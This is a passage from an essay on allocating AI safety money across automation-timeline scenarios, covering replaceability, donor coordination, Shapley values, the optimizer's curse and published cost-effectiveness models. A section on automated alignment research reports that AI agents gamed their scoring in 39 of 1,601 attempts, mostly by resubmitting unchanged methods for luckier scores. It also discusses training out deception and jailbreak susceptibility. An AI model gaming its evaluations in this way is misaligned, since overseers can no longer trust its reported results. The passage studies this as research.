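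80,000 Hours now thinks r is often well below 1. The employer may not find anyone else, the second-best candidate may be much worse, and that candidate can do something useful elsewhere if not hired. Suppose an AI safety group's first choice would do work worth 10 a year and its second choice work worth 7, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the job stays empty if the first choice turns it down. Without the first choice, the group would get work worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 on average, so r is 0.42 and the first choice adds 5.8. If the second choice would otherwise do work worth 3 elsewhere, the first choice adds another 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 by taking the job, for a total of 7.6.

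The second-choice candidate may displace someone else in her new job, who then displaces another person. *Which ethical careers make a difference* (Todd, 2012) calls this the Iteration Effect and considers the impact of each step in the chain.

For grants, r depends partly on what donors tell each other. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first has a reason to give the charity nothing and spend the money elsewhere, so both have a reason to keep quiet and wait.

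In 2014, GiveWell thought SCI, a health charity, should raise $6.3 million, but a donor planning to give $1 million wanted it to receive more. If GiveWell had reduced its own recommendations by $1 million in response, SCI would still have raised $6.3 million and the donor's r would have been 1. If the donor had kept the plan secret, SCI would have raised $7.3 million and r would have been 0. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million, which made r 0.5.

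A small donor to AI safety has a similar problem with Coefficient Giving, which supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money. If she funds a group that Coefficient Giving was about to fund, she has in effect given Coefficient Giving the money, and how much good she does depends on what it funds instead.

Computing power can move in the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because it might be able to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent the following week, but an increase in such training on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The restriction may have worked well as a security measure, but for someone who had campaigned for it in order to reduce total training, r would have been about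 0.85.

### Why the share may rise with time

Others may do the same work, but later. Suppose a government would fund a method for monitoring AI systems two years after a foundation could. If AI systems take over AI research next year, the government will be too late, so r is 0. If this happens in 2045, the foundation's head start will probably make little difference, and r is close to 1.

Later scenarios also give more people time to get involved. Forethought adds that if takeoff is slower, governments and other institutions can still mobilise after it has started. It expects them to understand the problem better by then, so their money should achieve more. It concludes that if AI research is automated later, the world is more likely to deal adequately with takeover risk without the present AI safety community.

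But r could also fall. A long slump in AI might make governments and donors lose interest, or governments might spend their money on military AI instead. Later work by governments and donors may also depend on what people do now. A government institute founded in 2035 will need experienced staff, and if nobody trains them in the next few years, the institute may achieve little. A training programme could therefore have a low or even negative r in Late, although governments will be spending far more on AI safety by then.

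### The three projects again

The payoffs for Projects A, B and C should measure how much each project adds beyond what would have happened anyway. Suppose the funder learns that her advisers assumed nobody else would do any of the work. She now estimates that others would do 20 per cent of it in Early, 50 per cent in Middle and 80 per cent in Late, and that they have nothing else useful to do. She therefore multiplies the payoffs by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

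| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected impact | Before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | | |
| Share others would supply (r) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | | |
| Project A | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.64 | 2.2 |
| Project B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Project C | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.44 | 2.7 |

Correcting for what others would have done anyway removes nearly half of Project C's expected impact but only a quarter of Project A's, so Project A is the best choice again. Project C had overtaken it by achieving more in the Middle and Late scenarios, where others would do most of the work. The correction also raises Early's leverage weight from 50 to 67 per cent.

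If r, the share of the work that others would do anyway, were the same in all three scenarios, every project would lose the same proportion of its value and Project C would stay ahead. If r is 0.2 in Early, Project A takes the lead once r reaches about 0.49 in both Middle and Late.

The share of work that others would do anyway can also differ between projects in the same scenario. AI companies have their own reasons to pay for the computer security that Project C would improve, since a theft of their models could cost them a great deal. If others would do more than about 31 per cent of Project A's work in Early, instead of 20 per cent, Project C is ahead again.

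### Research that AI systems may do

Project A's r in Early could be that high if AI systems can do some of the work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

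For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, spent about half an hour using it to train a small open model, received a score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. They could build on each other's results but could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

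The automated researchers found ways to reduce all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the researchers had never been told about and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements also mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 per cent. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human.

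The automated researchers had an advantage in this comparison because they could test and revise their ideas, whereas the humans had to submit a method without trying it. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

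The approach was also tried on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it, and the model then scored 65 per cent on a test covering the same ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. That is striking for about 2,400 training examples, but it doesn't show that the early version was nearly as safe as the released version in other respects.

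In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

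The agents still need a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

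### What becomes replaceable and what becomes more valuable

Someone who plans to spend 2027 looking for a better way to train sycophancy out of a small model should probably assume a high r, even in Early, because AI systems can already do much of this work cheaply. But someone still has to pay for them and assign them to the problem, and an AI company may prefer to use its agents and chips to build more capable models.

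Her time needn't go to waste if her work is automated. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far too few people to pursue all its exciting research directions. If she moves to another direction that is 90 per cent as valuable, v is 0.9, and she loses little to automation.

Building tests becomes more valuable when research is automated. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers need a score to optimise, so they can't work on a fault that nobody has noticed or learned to measure. Methods developed against a single benchmark also didn't generalise. A person who spends a year creating several good tests for a new fault could therefore make a large amount of automated work possible.

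Published research may gain value too. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the automated methods built on an approach from a 2023 paper. In a comparison that Chen and colleagues ran only once, the agents closed 29 per cent of the safety gap with an initial literature survey and 21 per cent without it. So a researcher who publishes a new approach today may be doing work that AI systems can't yet do without her, even if they later improve on it faster than she can.

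Much alignment research cannot be scored reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such problems could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. A company could then wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives reasons this problem may be worse than in human research. The mistakes that remain after training may be mainly those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and they may not resemble human mistakes. The AI systems' arguments may be too difficult for people to assess, and systems that share training data may make the same errors.

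If these systems produce a hundred papers that nobody can check, we shouldn't count all hundred as replacing human work. The ability to check papers and catch cheating becomes more valuable. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated attempts. Mostly, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI system that pursued a high score more strongly could cheat in much worse ways.

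AI systems may also replace some of the work on checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that automated researchers could do a huge amount of the testing needed to improve methods of evaluating AI research. Work on checking is still a safer choice than work on known faults with good benchmarks, but its r may rise too.

### Sharing the credit

When a project needs money from two funders, each can claim the whole result. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, and project P needs $2,000 and produces a benefit of 15. If both give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because neither gift would have achieved anything without the other, but the total benefit is only 15. If they instead funded projects Q and R, which need $1,000 each and produce a benefit of 10 each, the total benefit would be 20.

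The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. If the contributors join one at a time, each gets credit for what they add. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining. At P, Alice adds nothing if she joins first and 15 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 7.5, and so is Bob's. If they fund Q and R instead, each has a Shapley value of 10.

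Sempere argues that donors should therefore maximise their Shapley values. Alice and Bob would then choose Q and R and produce 20, whereas if each maximised counterfactual impact they would choose P and produce 15. This is only partly right, because counterfactual reasoning also leads Alice to Q if she expects Bob to fund R. Her $1,000 would then achieve nothing if she gave it to P and 10 if she gave it to Q. But if each expects the other to choose P, neither can improve the result by switching alone, because the world would lose 15 and gain only 10.

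Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total value produced. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. If three equally good candidates with nothing else to do apply for a job that produces 100 units of value, each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere calculates Shapley values of 75 for the organisation and about 8 for each candidate.

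However, a donor wants to know what her choice will change, and her fair share of the credit can be a poor guide to that. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back, Alice should complete P, because this adds 15 and funding Q adds only 10. If she compared her 7.5 share of the credit with 10, she would choose Q.

Shapley values can also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose another donor is certain to fund a safety project worth 3, while a project worth 1 has no other supporter. Alice's Shapley value is 1.5 if she joins in funding the first project and 1 if she funds the second, but only the second needs her money.

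A donor can avoid both mistakes by treating decisions that others have already made as fixed and sharing credit only among people who are still deciding. But it may be hard to tell which decisions are fixed, since a foundation that has settled this year's grants may still change next year's in response to hers. For a single grant, she should estimate r as well as she can. The Shapley value is more useful when several funders are planning together, since it discourages them from all claiming the same benefit.

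### When many donors use the same weights

With the logarithmic returns assumed earlier, a single funder with $400 million should give $260 million to Early and $140 million to Middle. Suppose the money instead belongs to forty donors with $10 million each. Each donor calculates that the next dollar does more good in Early and gives everything there, which would be the right choice if the other 39 gave nothing.

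Together they have lowered Early's probability times payoff from 1.8 to 0.36, while Middle's is still 1.2, so the last dollar in Early does less than a third as much good as it would have done in Middle. If they all notice the mistake and give their next $400 million to Middle, they will overshoot again, this time by $100 million.

They could avoid this by giving one at a time and publishing a running total. The first five would choose Early. After that, the two products would be equal, and 21 of the remaining 35 donors would give to Early and 14 to Middle. Alternatively, each donor could split her own gift 65 to 35, as long as she knew roughly how much the others had and trusted them to do the same.

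If donors disagree about where money should go, publishing every gift lets them cancel out each other's choices. GiveWell chose a compromise in which Good Ventures, the large foundation it advised, announced its grants before most individual donors gave, so that the foundation couldn't adjust its grants in response. GiveWell also planned to tell donors when a charity was sure to receive as much money as it could use well, but not to publish frequent updates before then.

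A large funder might also leave part of a charity's budget for other donors to fill, so that those donors don't withdraw. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that this treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything to deserve it. The practice could also leave good work unfunded if the smaller donors don't have enough money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes a more formal system. Advisers estimate how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant as its grant grows, then adjust these estimates after discussing them. Funders make similar estimates of how much money they want each adviser to direct. A simulation then shows the resulting grants, so participants can spot excessive grants before anyone pays.

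Donors can also make the opposite mistake and all leave the same work to each other. Suppose the forty donors set r at 0.8 in Late because each expects the rest to pay for most of the work there. If none of them funds that work and nobody else does either, the true r is 0. Project C's expected impact is then 1.92, compared with 1.64 for Project A, so all forty have chosen the wrong project because of the correction. Donors who plan together can avoid this by including in r only what governments, companies and donors outside their group would do.

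## Errors in the estimates of influence

A funder has to guess both the payoff of a project or scenario and the share that others would supply, which she uses to correct the payoff. Her overestimates and underestimates won't cancel out if she acts on the highest estimate, because a project or scenario is more likely to rank first when she has overestimated it.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose three projects are all worthless, and a funder's estimate of each one's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If she funds the project with the highest estimate, she will expect a value of 0.85 on average and get nothing. Companies bidding for a contract have a similar problem, because the lowest bid probably comes from a company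 that has underestimated its costs.

The disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values differ, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction because their simulation contained an error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best project 73 per cent of the time, but her expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. At two standard deviations apart, she picks the best project 92 per cent of the time and her expected disappointment is 0.21.

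Estimates of influence are usually wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount. Suppose a given effort has the same true influence in five equally likely scenarios, and the natural logarithm of each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the estimates will be between 0.37 and 2.7 times the true value. But the highest will typically be about 3.2 times the true value, and the lowest about 0.31 times. The scenario with the highest estimate will then seem to deserve about ten times as much weight as the one with the lowest, although they deserve the same.

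Errors in the estimates of influence can distort the ranking only if they differ between scenarios. A mistake that affects all five estimates equally, such as overrating what a year of research achieves, leaves the ranking unchanged.

The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a version that closely matches the funder's problem. Chance determines which of several situations holds, and the chooser then picks one of two options. If she takes the higher estimate in each situation and averages over the situations, she will overestimate how well she can do. The funder with Projects A, B and C calculated that she could achieve 3.6 if she learned which scenario held before choosing. That figure is probably too high, which would make waiting less attractive than it seemed.

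Errors can also distort leverage weights, because these use the best estimated payoff in each scenario. Suppose all the available projects are equally good, but the funder has considered ten for Early and only two for Late. With the same errors as before, her highest estimate will typically be 4.7 times too high in Early and 1.8 times too high in Late. Early's weight relative to Late will then be more than two and a half times what it should be, only because she considered more projects for Early.

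Gelman stresses that an overoptimistic estimate need not lead to a bad decision. If the funder knows equally little about every project, the one with the highest estimate is still her best choice. But the size of the estimate matters when she divides a large budget. In the earlier example, all of the first $50 million went to Early because the next grant there had a payoff of 6. If the true payoff is 4, Early has no advantage over Middle and she should start by funding both.

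She would still face the curse if she didn't write numbers down. Coverage Critic (2019), a blog, points out that informal judgements about where to give also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the chooser would have believed before making it. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior. For the ratio between the influence available in two scenarios, with a prior centred on no difference, the rule is

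corrected log ratio = estimated log ratio × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose the funder estimates that her effort would have six times as much influence in Early as in Middle, and the error in the natural logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 1. Her prior for the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, so she was about 95 per cent confident that neither scenario offered more than 2.7 times as much influence as the other. The error variance is 1 and the prior variance is 0.25, so she multiplies the logarithm of her estimate by 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or a fifth. The logarithm of 6 is 1.79, and a fifth of that is 0.36, which gives a corrected ratio of about 1.4.

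She should still think there is a 79 per cent chance that Early offers more influence. But Middle is a third more probable than Early, so she should now give the two scenarios almost the same weight.

Dario Amodei derived the same formula in a note for GiveWell and illustrated it with heights. In his example, men's heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and a very bad measuring method with an error of 30 inches puts Allan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. The corrected estimates are 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob, so a fivefold difference in the measurements almost disappears.

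The correction can reverse a ranking if some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose the funder compares scenarios A and B with a third scenario, C, using the same prior for both comparisons. She estimates that A has three times as much influence as C, with an error of only 0.3 because A closely resembles the present. She estimates that B has six times as much influence as C, with an error of 1. The corrected ratios are about 2.2 for A and 1.4 for B, so A deserves more weight if A and B are equally likely.

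Levin's multiplier of 3 for efforts before 2029 would shrink to about 1.25 with the prior of 0.5 and the error of 1. With Greenblatt's shares of important decisions, going straight to work needs a multiplier of only 1.2 to match the master's degree, so it would still be slightly better. With the slower shares, it needs a multiplier of 2, so the degree would now be better.

The correction works best when there is a record of similar cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of method to A/B tests, in which companies randomly show users different versions of a product. A company that has run thousands of tests can see how large the real effects usually are. Nobody has a record of past transitions to advanced AI, so the funder has to choose her prior largely by judgement.

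### Karnofsky's argument

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, makes a broader case against rough estimates. It responds to donors who accept that an estimate is very unreliable but use it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high. By that reasoning, a donor should prefer a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. If she guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, she should also let one child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit.

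The rating site BeerAdvocate avoided the restaurant mistake by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews would score 4.88.

Karnofsky's most striking example concerns claims whose possible error grows with their size. Suppose the value of a typical action is about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that a particular action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Its corrected value is then

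X ÷ (X² + 1)

The adjusted estimate is 0.5 if the claimed value X is 1, about 0.1 if X is 10, and about 0.01 if X is 100. Past a certain point, a larger claim should count for less. A cautious donor who multiplies the claim of 100 by 1 per cent gets 1, still a hundred times too high. Karnofsky thought arbitrary discounts of this kind were usually far too small.

A large estimate can become more credible when other independent estimates agree with it. Karnofsky's follow-up for GiveWell, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, gives an example with four independent estimates of 10, each as rough as before. The corrected value rises from 0.1 to almost 0.4. He therefore recommends examining a promising charity from many angles rather than calculating its value more elaborately.

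Ord, then at the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, replied that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, just as we should expect someone who scores 150 on one IQ test to score lower on the next. But he thought Karnofsky had conflated whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. A donor who makes the adjustment correctly can still choose the option with the highest expected value.

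Amodei took the disagreement to be mainly practical. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought explicit calculations often misled people, who were tempted to forget the caveats once they had written down the numbers. Another commenter worried that intuition often misses differences between projects, even though their true effects may vary by many orders of magnitude. Someone comparing AI scenarios could make either mistake, by trusting a calculated tenfold advantage that is mostly noise or by relying on intuition and missing a real one.

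### How the prior decides the result

Karnofsky admitted that his own prior was hard to justify. It is unclear whether a donor should compare a deworming charity with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind. When BeerAdvocate weakened its prior by reducing the number of imaginary reviews, its rankings changed dramatically and less well-known beers overtook the mainstream ones.

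In a comment on the post, David Barry calculated how a typical charity's cost per life saved depends on the assumed spread between charities. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the top 5 per cent of the range. If the middle 95 per cent of charities covered four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical charity would need about $4,500 to save a life. If they covered only one, it would need about $260. He later noted that he should also have adjusted the $100 estimate itself.

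The spread matters just as much for the funder who estimated a sixfold advantage for Early. The table gives both the prior and the error as standard deviations of the logarithm.

| Prior | 95 per cent confident that the true ratio is below | Corrected ratio if the error is 1 | Corrected ratio if the error is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
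| 2 | 50 to 1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

With an error of 1, Early deserves more weight than Middle only if the prior is wider than about 0.44. A funder who sets the width to 0.5 without much thought has therefore nearly decided which scenario gets more weight.

A prior of 0.5 looks too narrow. It gives odds of about 6,000 to one against Early truly having six times as much influence as Middle. Yet growth in the field from 1,000 to 10,000 people could by itself produce a tenfold difference.

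The shape of the prior also matters. Ord objected that the bell curve in Karnofsky's model was wrong for extreme claims, even on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the funder keeps her prior standard deviation of 0.5 but allows a 10 per cent chance that scenarios vary much more, with a standard deviation of 2. Her sixfold estimate then shrinks to about 1.6 instead of 1.4, but an estimated hundredfold advantage shrinks only to about 37 instead of 2.5. Someone who argues that one scenario matters vastly more than the others therefore relies mainly on the belief that such differences are possible.

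Even with good data, an estimate of influence may depend on the choice of prior. *Bayesian Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Using Individual-Level Data* (Ling, Gabrio and Baio, 2025) examines the priors that health economists use for how much patients' costs vary. Changing only the upper limit of the prior could greatly change a treatment's estimated cost, and might change whether the treatment counted as cost-effective.

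### When probability and influence are linked

A funder can also make an error by averaging probabilities and influences separately before multiplying them. Suppose two advisers, whom she trusts equally, disagree about Early. One gives it a probability of 0.5 and says Project A would have an influence of 2 there. The other gives 0.1 and 10. The averages are 0.3 and 6, the figures in the original table, and they multiply to 1.8. But each adviser's own figures multiply to 1, so the average contribution from Early is also 1.

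A comment on *Point estimates are fine for multiplication, lossy for division* attaches the necessary condition, which is that averages can be multiplied if the quantities are independent. In general,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is −0.8, because the adviser with the higher probability has the lower influence.

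The two advisers could easily have reasons for this pattern. The first might think the signs of early automation are already obvious, so many people are preparing for it and one more project will add little. The second might think early automation is unlikely and would take almost everyone by surprise, leaving much useful work undone. If only their views on Early differ, Project A's expected impact falls from 2.2 to 1.4, below Project B's 1.8.

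In other cases, advisers who assign a scenario a higher probability may also assign it a higher influence. An adviser who expects today's methods to lead quickly to automated AI research may also expect today's safety techniques to work on the resulting systems, while another adviser may doubt both. If the first estimates a probability of 0.5 and an influence of 10, and the second estimates 0.1 and 2, the average of their products is 2.6. Multiplying their average probability by their average influence understates this, giving 1.8.

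The remedy is to ask each adviser for a probability and an influence estimate, multiply the two, and then average the products across advisers. A funder who takes probabilities from one group of forecasters and influence estimates from another can't do this. Levin's calculation has this weakness, because he combined Greenblatt's shares of important decisions with multipliers based on a survey of other people.

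### Both corrections together

Suppose the funder now corrects the payoffs for both stakes and replaceability, using the same figures as before. She multiplies the payoffs by 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 in Early, 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 in Middle and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in Late.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
| Project A | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Project B | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
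| Project C | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 1.66 |

Project A leads Project C by less than 4 per cent. The two corrections partly offset each other, because the higher stakes in Middle favour Project C but the work that others would do there counts against it. The corrections may also be linked. If the future would be better in Middle because governments respond well, those governments will probably do more of the safety work too.

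Project A's payoff of 6 in Early is the highest in the original table, so it is the payoff most likely to be inflated by the optimizer's curse. Suppose the logarithm of every payoff has a standard error of 0.4, and the prior is centred on a payoff of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. The 6 shrinks to about 5.2 and Project C's payoffs of 3 shrink to about 2.8, which puts Project C ahead by 1.57 to 1.55.

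### Break-even values

The funder can ask how low the estimate of 6 would have to be to change her choice, instead of arguing about whether 6 is right. In each row of the table, only one estimate changes.

| Estimate | Value used | Project C takes the lead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Project A's original payoff in Early | 6 | below about 5.7 |
| Probability of Early | 30% | below about 28% |
| Share of the work others would do in Early | 20% | above about 27% |
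| Share of the work others would do in Middle | 50% | below about 44% |
| Relative value of avoiding takeover in Middle | 1.4 | above about 1.56 |

Nobody can estimate any of these quantities that precisely, so the funder should treat the two projects as tied. She can be much more confident in rejecting Project B. Its original payoff in Late would have to be about 13 instead of 1 for the project to match Project A.

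Forethought admitted that its ranking of dates for automation was just as fragile. The funder's decision would also depend on which of Forethought's two researchers supplied the figures. Project A leads Project C by 1.70 to 1.59 with Mia's values for avoiding takeover, but Project C leads by 1.77 to 1.75 with Will's.

The researchers disagree far more about how good the future will be than about how the dates compare. Mia's value for 2027 is almost five times Will's, but much of the disagreement cancels out when each divides the value for one date by the value for another. If an experienced researcher thinks she could reduce takeover risk three times as much in 2027 as in 2035, her ratio is well above the break-even value on either set of figures. She needs to know whose figures are right only if her estimate is badly inflated.

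### Ranges, second opinions and research

Giving a range for every input shows how much confidence the final number deserves. But combining all the lowest values, or all the highest, makes the final range too wide. If three inputs could each be off by a factor of 2, multiplying the worst cases gives a factor of 8. If the errors are independent, some will usually offset others, so the equivalent range for the product is a factor of about 3.3.

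Averaging independent estimates reduces the error itself. If four advisers all estimate a sixfold advantage for Early, and their errors are independent, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected ratio rises from 1.4 to 2.4. If the advisers have read the same essays and talked to each other, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to about 1.7. Will credits Mia with one of his arguments, for example, so their agreement on 2035 is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be. Advisers should therefore write down their estimates before discussing them.

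The funder should research the numbers that could change her choice. Suppose she thinks Project A's original payoff in Early is equally likely to be 3 or 9, which still averages 6. After both corrections, Project A's expected impact would be 1.00 if the payoff is 3 and 2.44 if it is 9. If she could find out which before choosing, she would fund Project C if it is 3 and Project A if it is 9, which would raise her average expected impact from 1.72 to about 2.05. If impact is proportional to spending, she could use up to 16 per cent of her budget to find out and still expect more impact than if she chose without knowing.

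She might pay for just one of Project A's safety plans and see whether a company adopts it. She would learn more from that than from another round of guesses about the payoff. But the trial has to be short, because in Early a delay of several months could reduce the value of Project A by more than the information is worth.

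## The cost-effectiveness models that AI safety funders use

Researchers and funders have published models that do sums like those for Projects A, B and C, but with many more inputs. At least one is now used to allocate money. Most of the models have no input for when powerful AI will arrive, so a funder who wants to weight scenarios has to do so herself before entering her numbers.

### Risk reduced per dollar

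The simplest models divide a reduction in the risk of catastrophe by its cost. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures risk in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so lowering the risk by one percentage point averts 10,000 of them.

*Expected impact of a career in AI safety* estimates one researcher's impact from that of the whole field. It assumes that alignment researchers together have a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work could plausibly matter, then divides that chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average researcher's impact, not the impact of adding one more. A field of 500 people is probably much more than half as likely to succeed as a field of 1,000. The commenter would instead assume that each doubling of total effort removes a certain amount of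 risk.

The difference between average and marginal impact can be large. Suppose 1,000 researchers have contributed equally to a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of doom, and each of the last five doublings of total effort produced 2 of those points. The average researcher has then averted 100 microdooms, but one more researcher would avert only about 29.

*Introducing Impact List* presents a website that ranks 73 wealthy philanthropists by the number of lives their donations can be expected to save. The site sorts donations into 28 cause areas, each with its own cost per life saved. A reader who disputes some of the site's other figures quotes its cost for AI safety as $1.2 million per microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, averting one microdoom would save 8,000 lives in expectation,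 at a cost of $150 each.

A single figure of this kind is an average over all AI scenarios. If a donor becomes convinced that AI systems will take over AI research in 2027 rather than 2045, the figure stays at $1.2 million until someone re-estimates it.

### Counting years of research

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models to help it choose between programmes that bring people into the field. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which are years of research that would not have happened without the programme, adjusted for the quality and relevance of the work. These are some of the results for programmes aimed at professionals:

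| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize competition on detecting hidden faults in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event is estimated to be about 74 times as cost-effective as the competition, at $35 per year of research. That estimate is probably too high, because the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse). It is also an average. A million dollars would pay for 192 such events, and the last is unlikely to attract as many new researchers as the first.

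The inputs are rough. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that most of its assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and were then adjusted for consistency. The modellers hadn't discussed the Atlas Fellowship numbers with the programme's key organisers. The Center meant the models to support its decisions rather than determine them.

The totals don't show when the research would happen. Suppose one programme adds 100 research years before the end of 2028, and another adds 150, all of them after 2030. The second programme's research would come too late if AI systems take over AI research before 2029. If that scenario is more than one-third likely, the first programme adds more useful research in expectation. A modeller could discount later years at a fixed annual rate, but the discount would be the same whether automation came early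 or late. To use scenario weights, the Center would have to report research years by date and estimate how much risk a year of research removes in each scenario.

### Rethink Priorities' two models

The research organisation Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares work on global health, animal welfare and threats to human survival, in 2023. The user enters a range of possible values for each input. The software draws 150,000 sets of values at random, calculates a result for each, and reports how much good $1,000 does, measured in units based on years of healthy human life.

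For a project meant to prevent extinction, many draws show no effect, because humanity survives without the project or dies out despite it. In a few, the project saves a civilisation that lasts for thousands of years and spreads through the galaxy. In a few others, it backfires and causes extinction. With inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, such projects had the highest expected value in the long term. But when the model allowed for a long future, 150,000 draws were too few to show even whether the average was positive, and the average stabilised only after billions of draws.

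Timelines enter this model indirectly, through the yearly risk of extinction that the user sets for different periods. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can put more of the risk in the next few years. In the model, the project then removes a proportion of the yearly risk. This is the same assumption that made Greenblatt's most dangerous plan look like the best one to work on. A user who doubts this assumption could run the model once for each scenario and weight the results herself.

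The newer model is in use. Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May, which pools donations and divides them between other funds. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much good each fund does per dollar, as a range of possible results.
2. Describe several worldviews, each with its own answers to questions such as how much animals matter and how much risk to accept, and give each one a probability.
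3. Score every fund under every worldview.
4. Allocate the budget $2 million at a time to the funds with the best scores, lowering a fund's score whenever it receives money.

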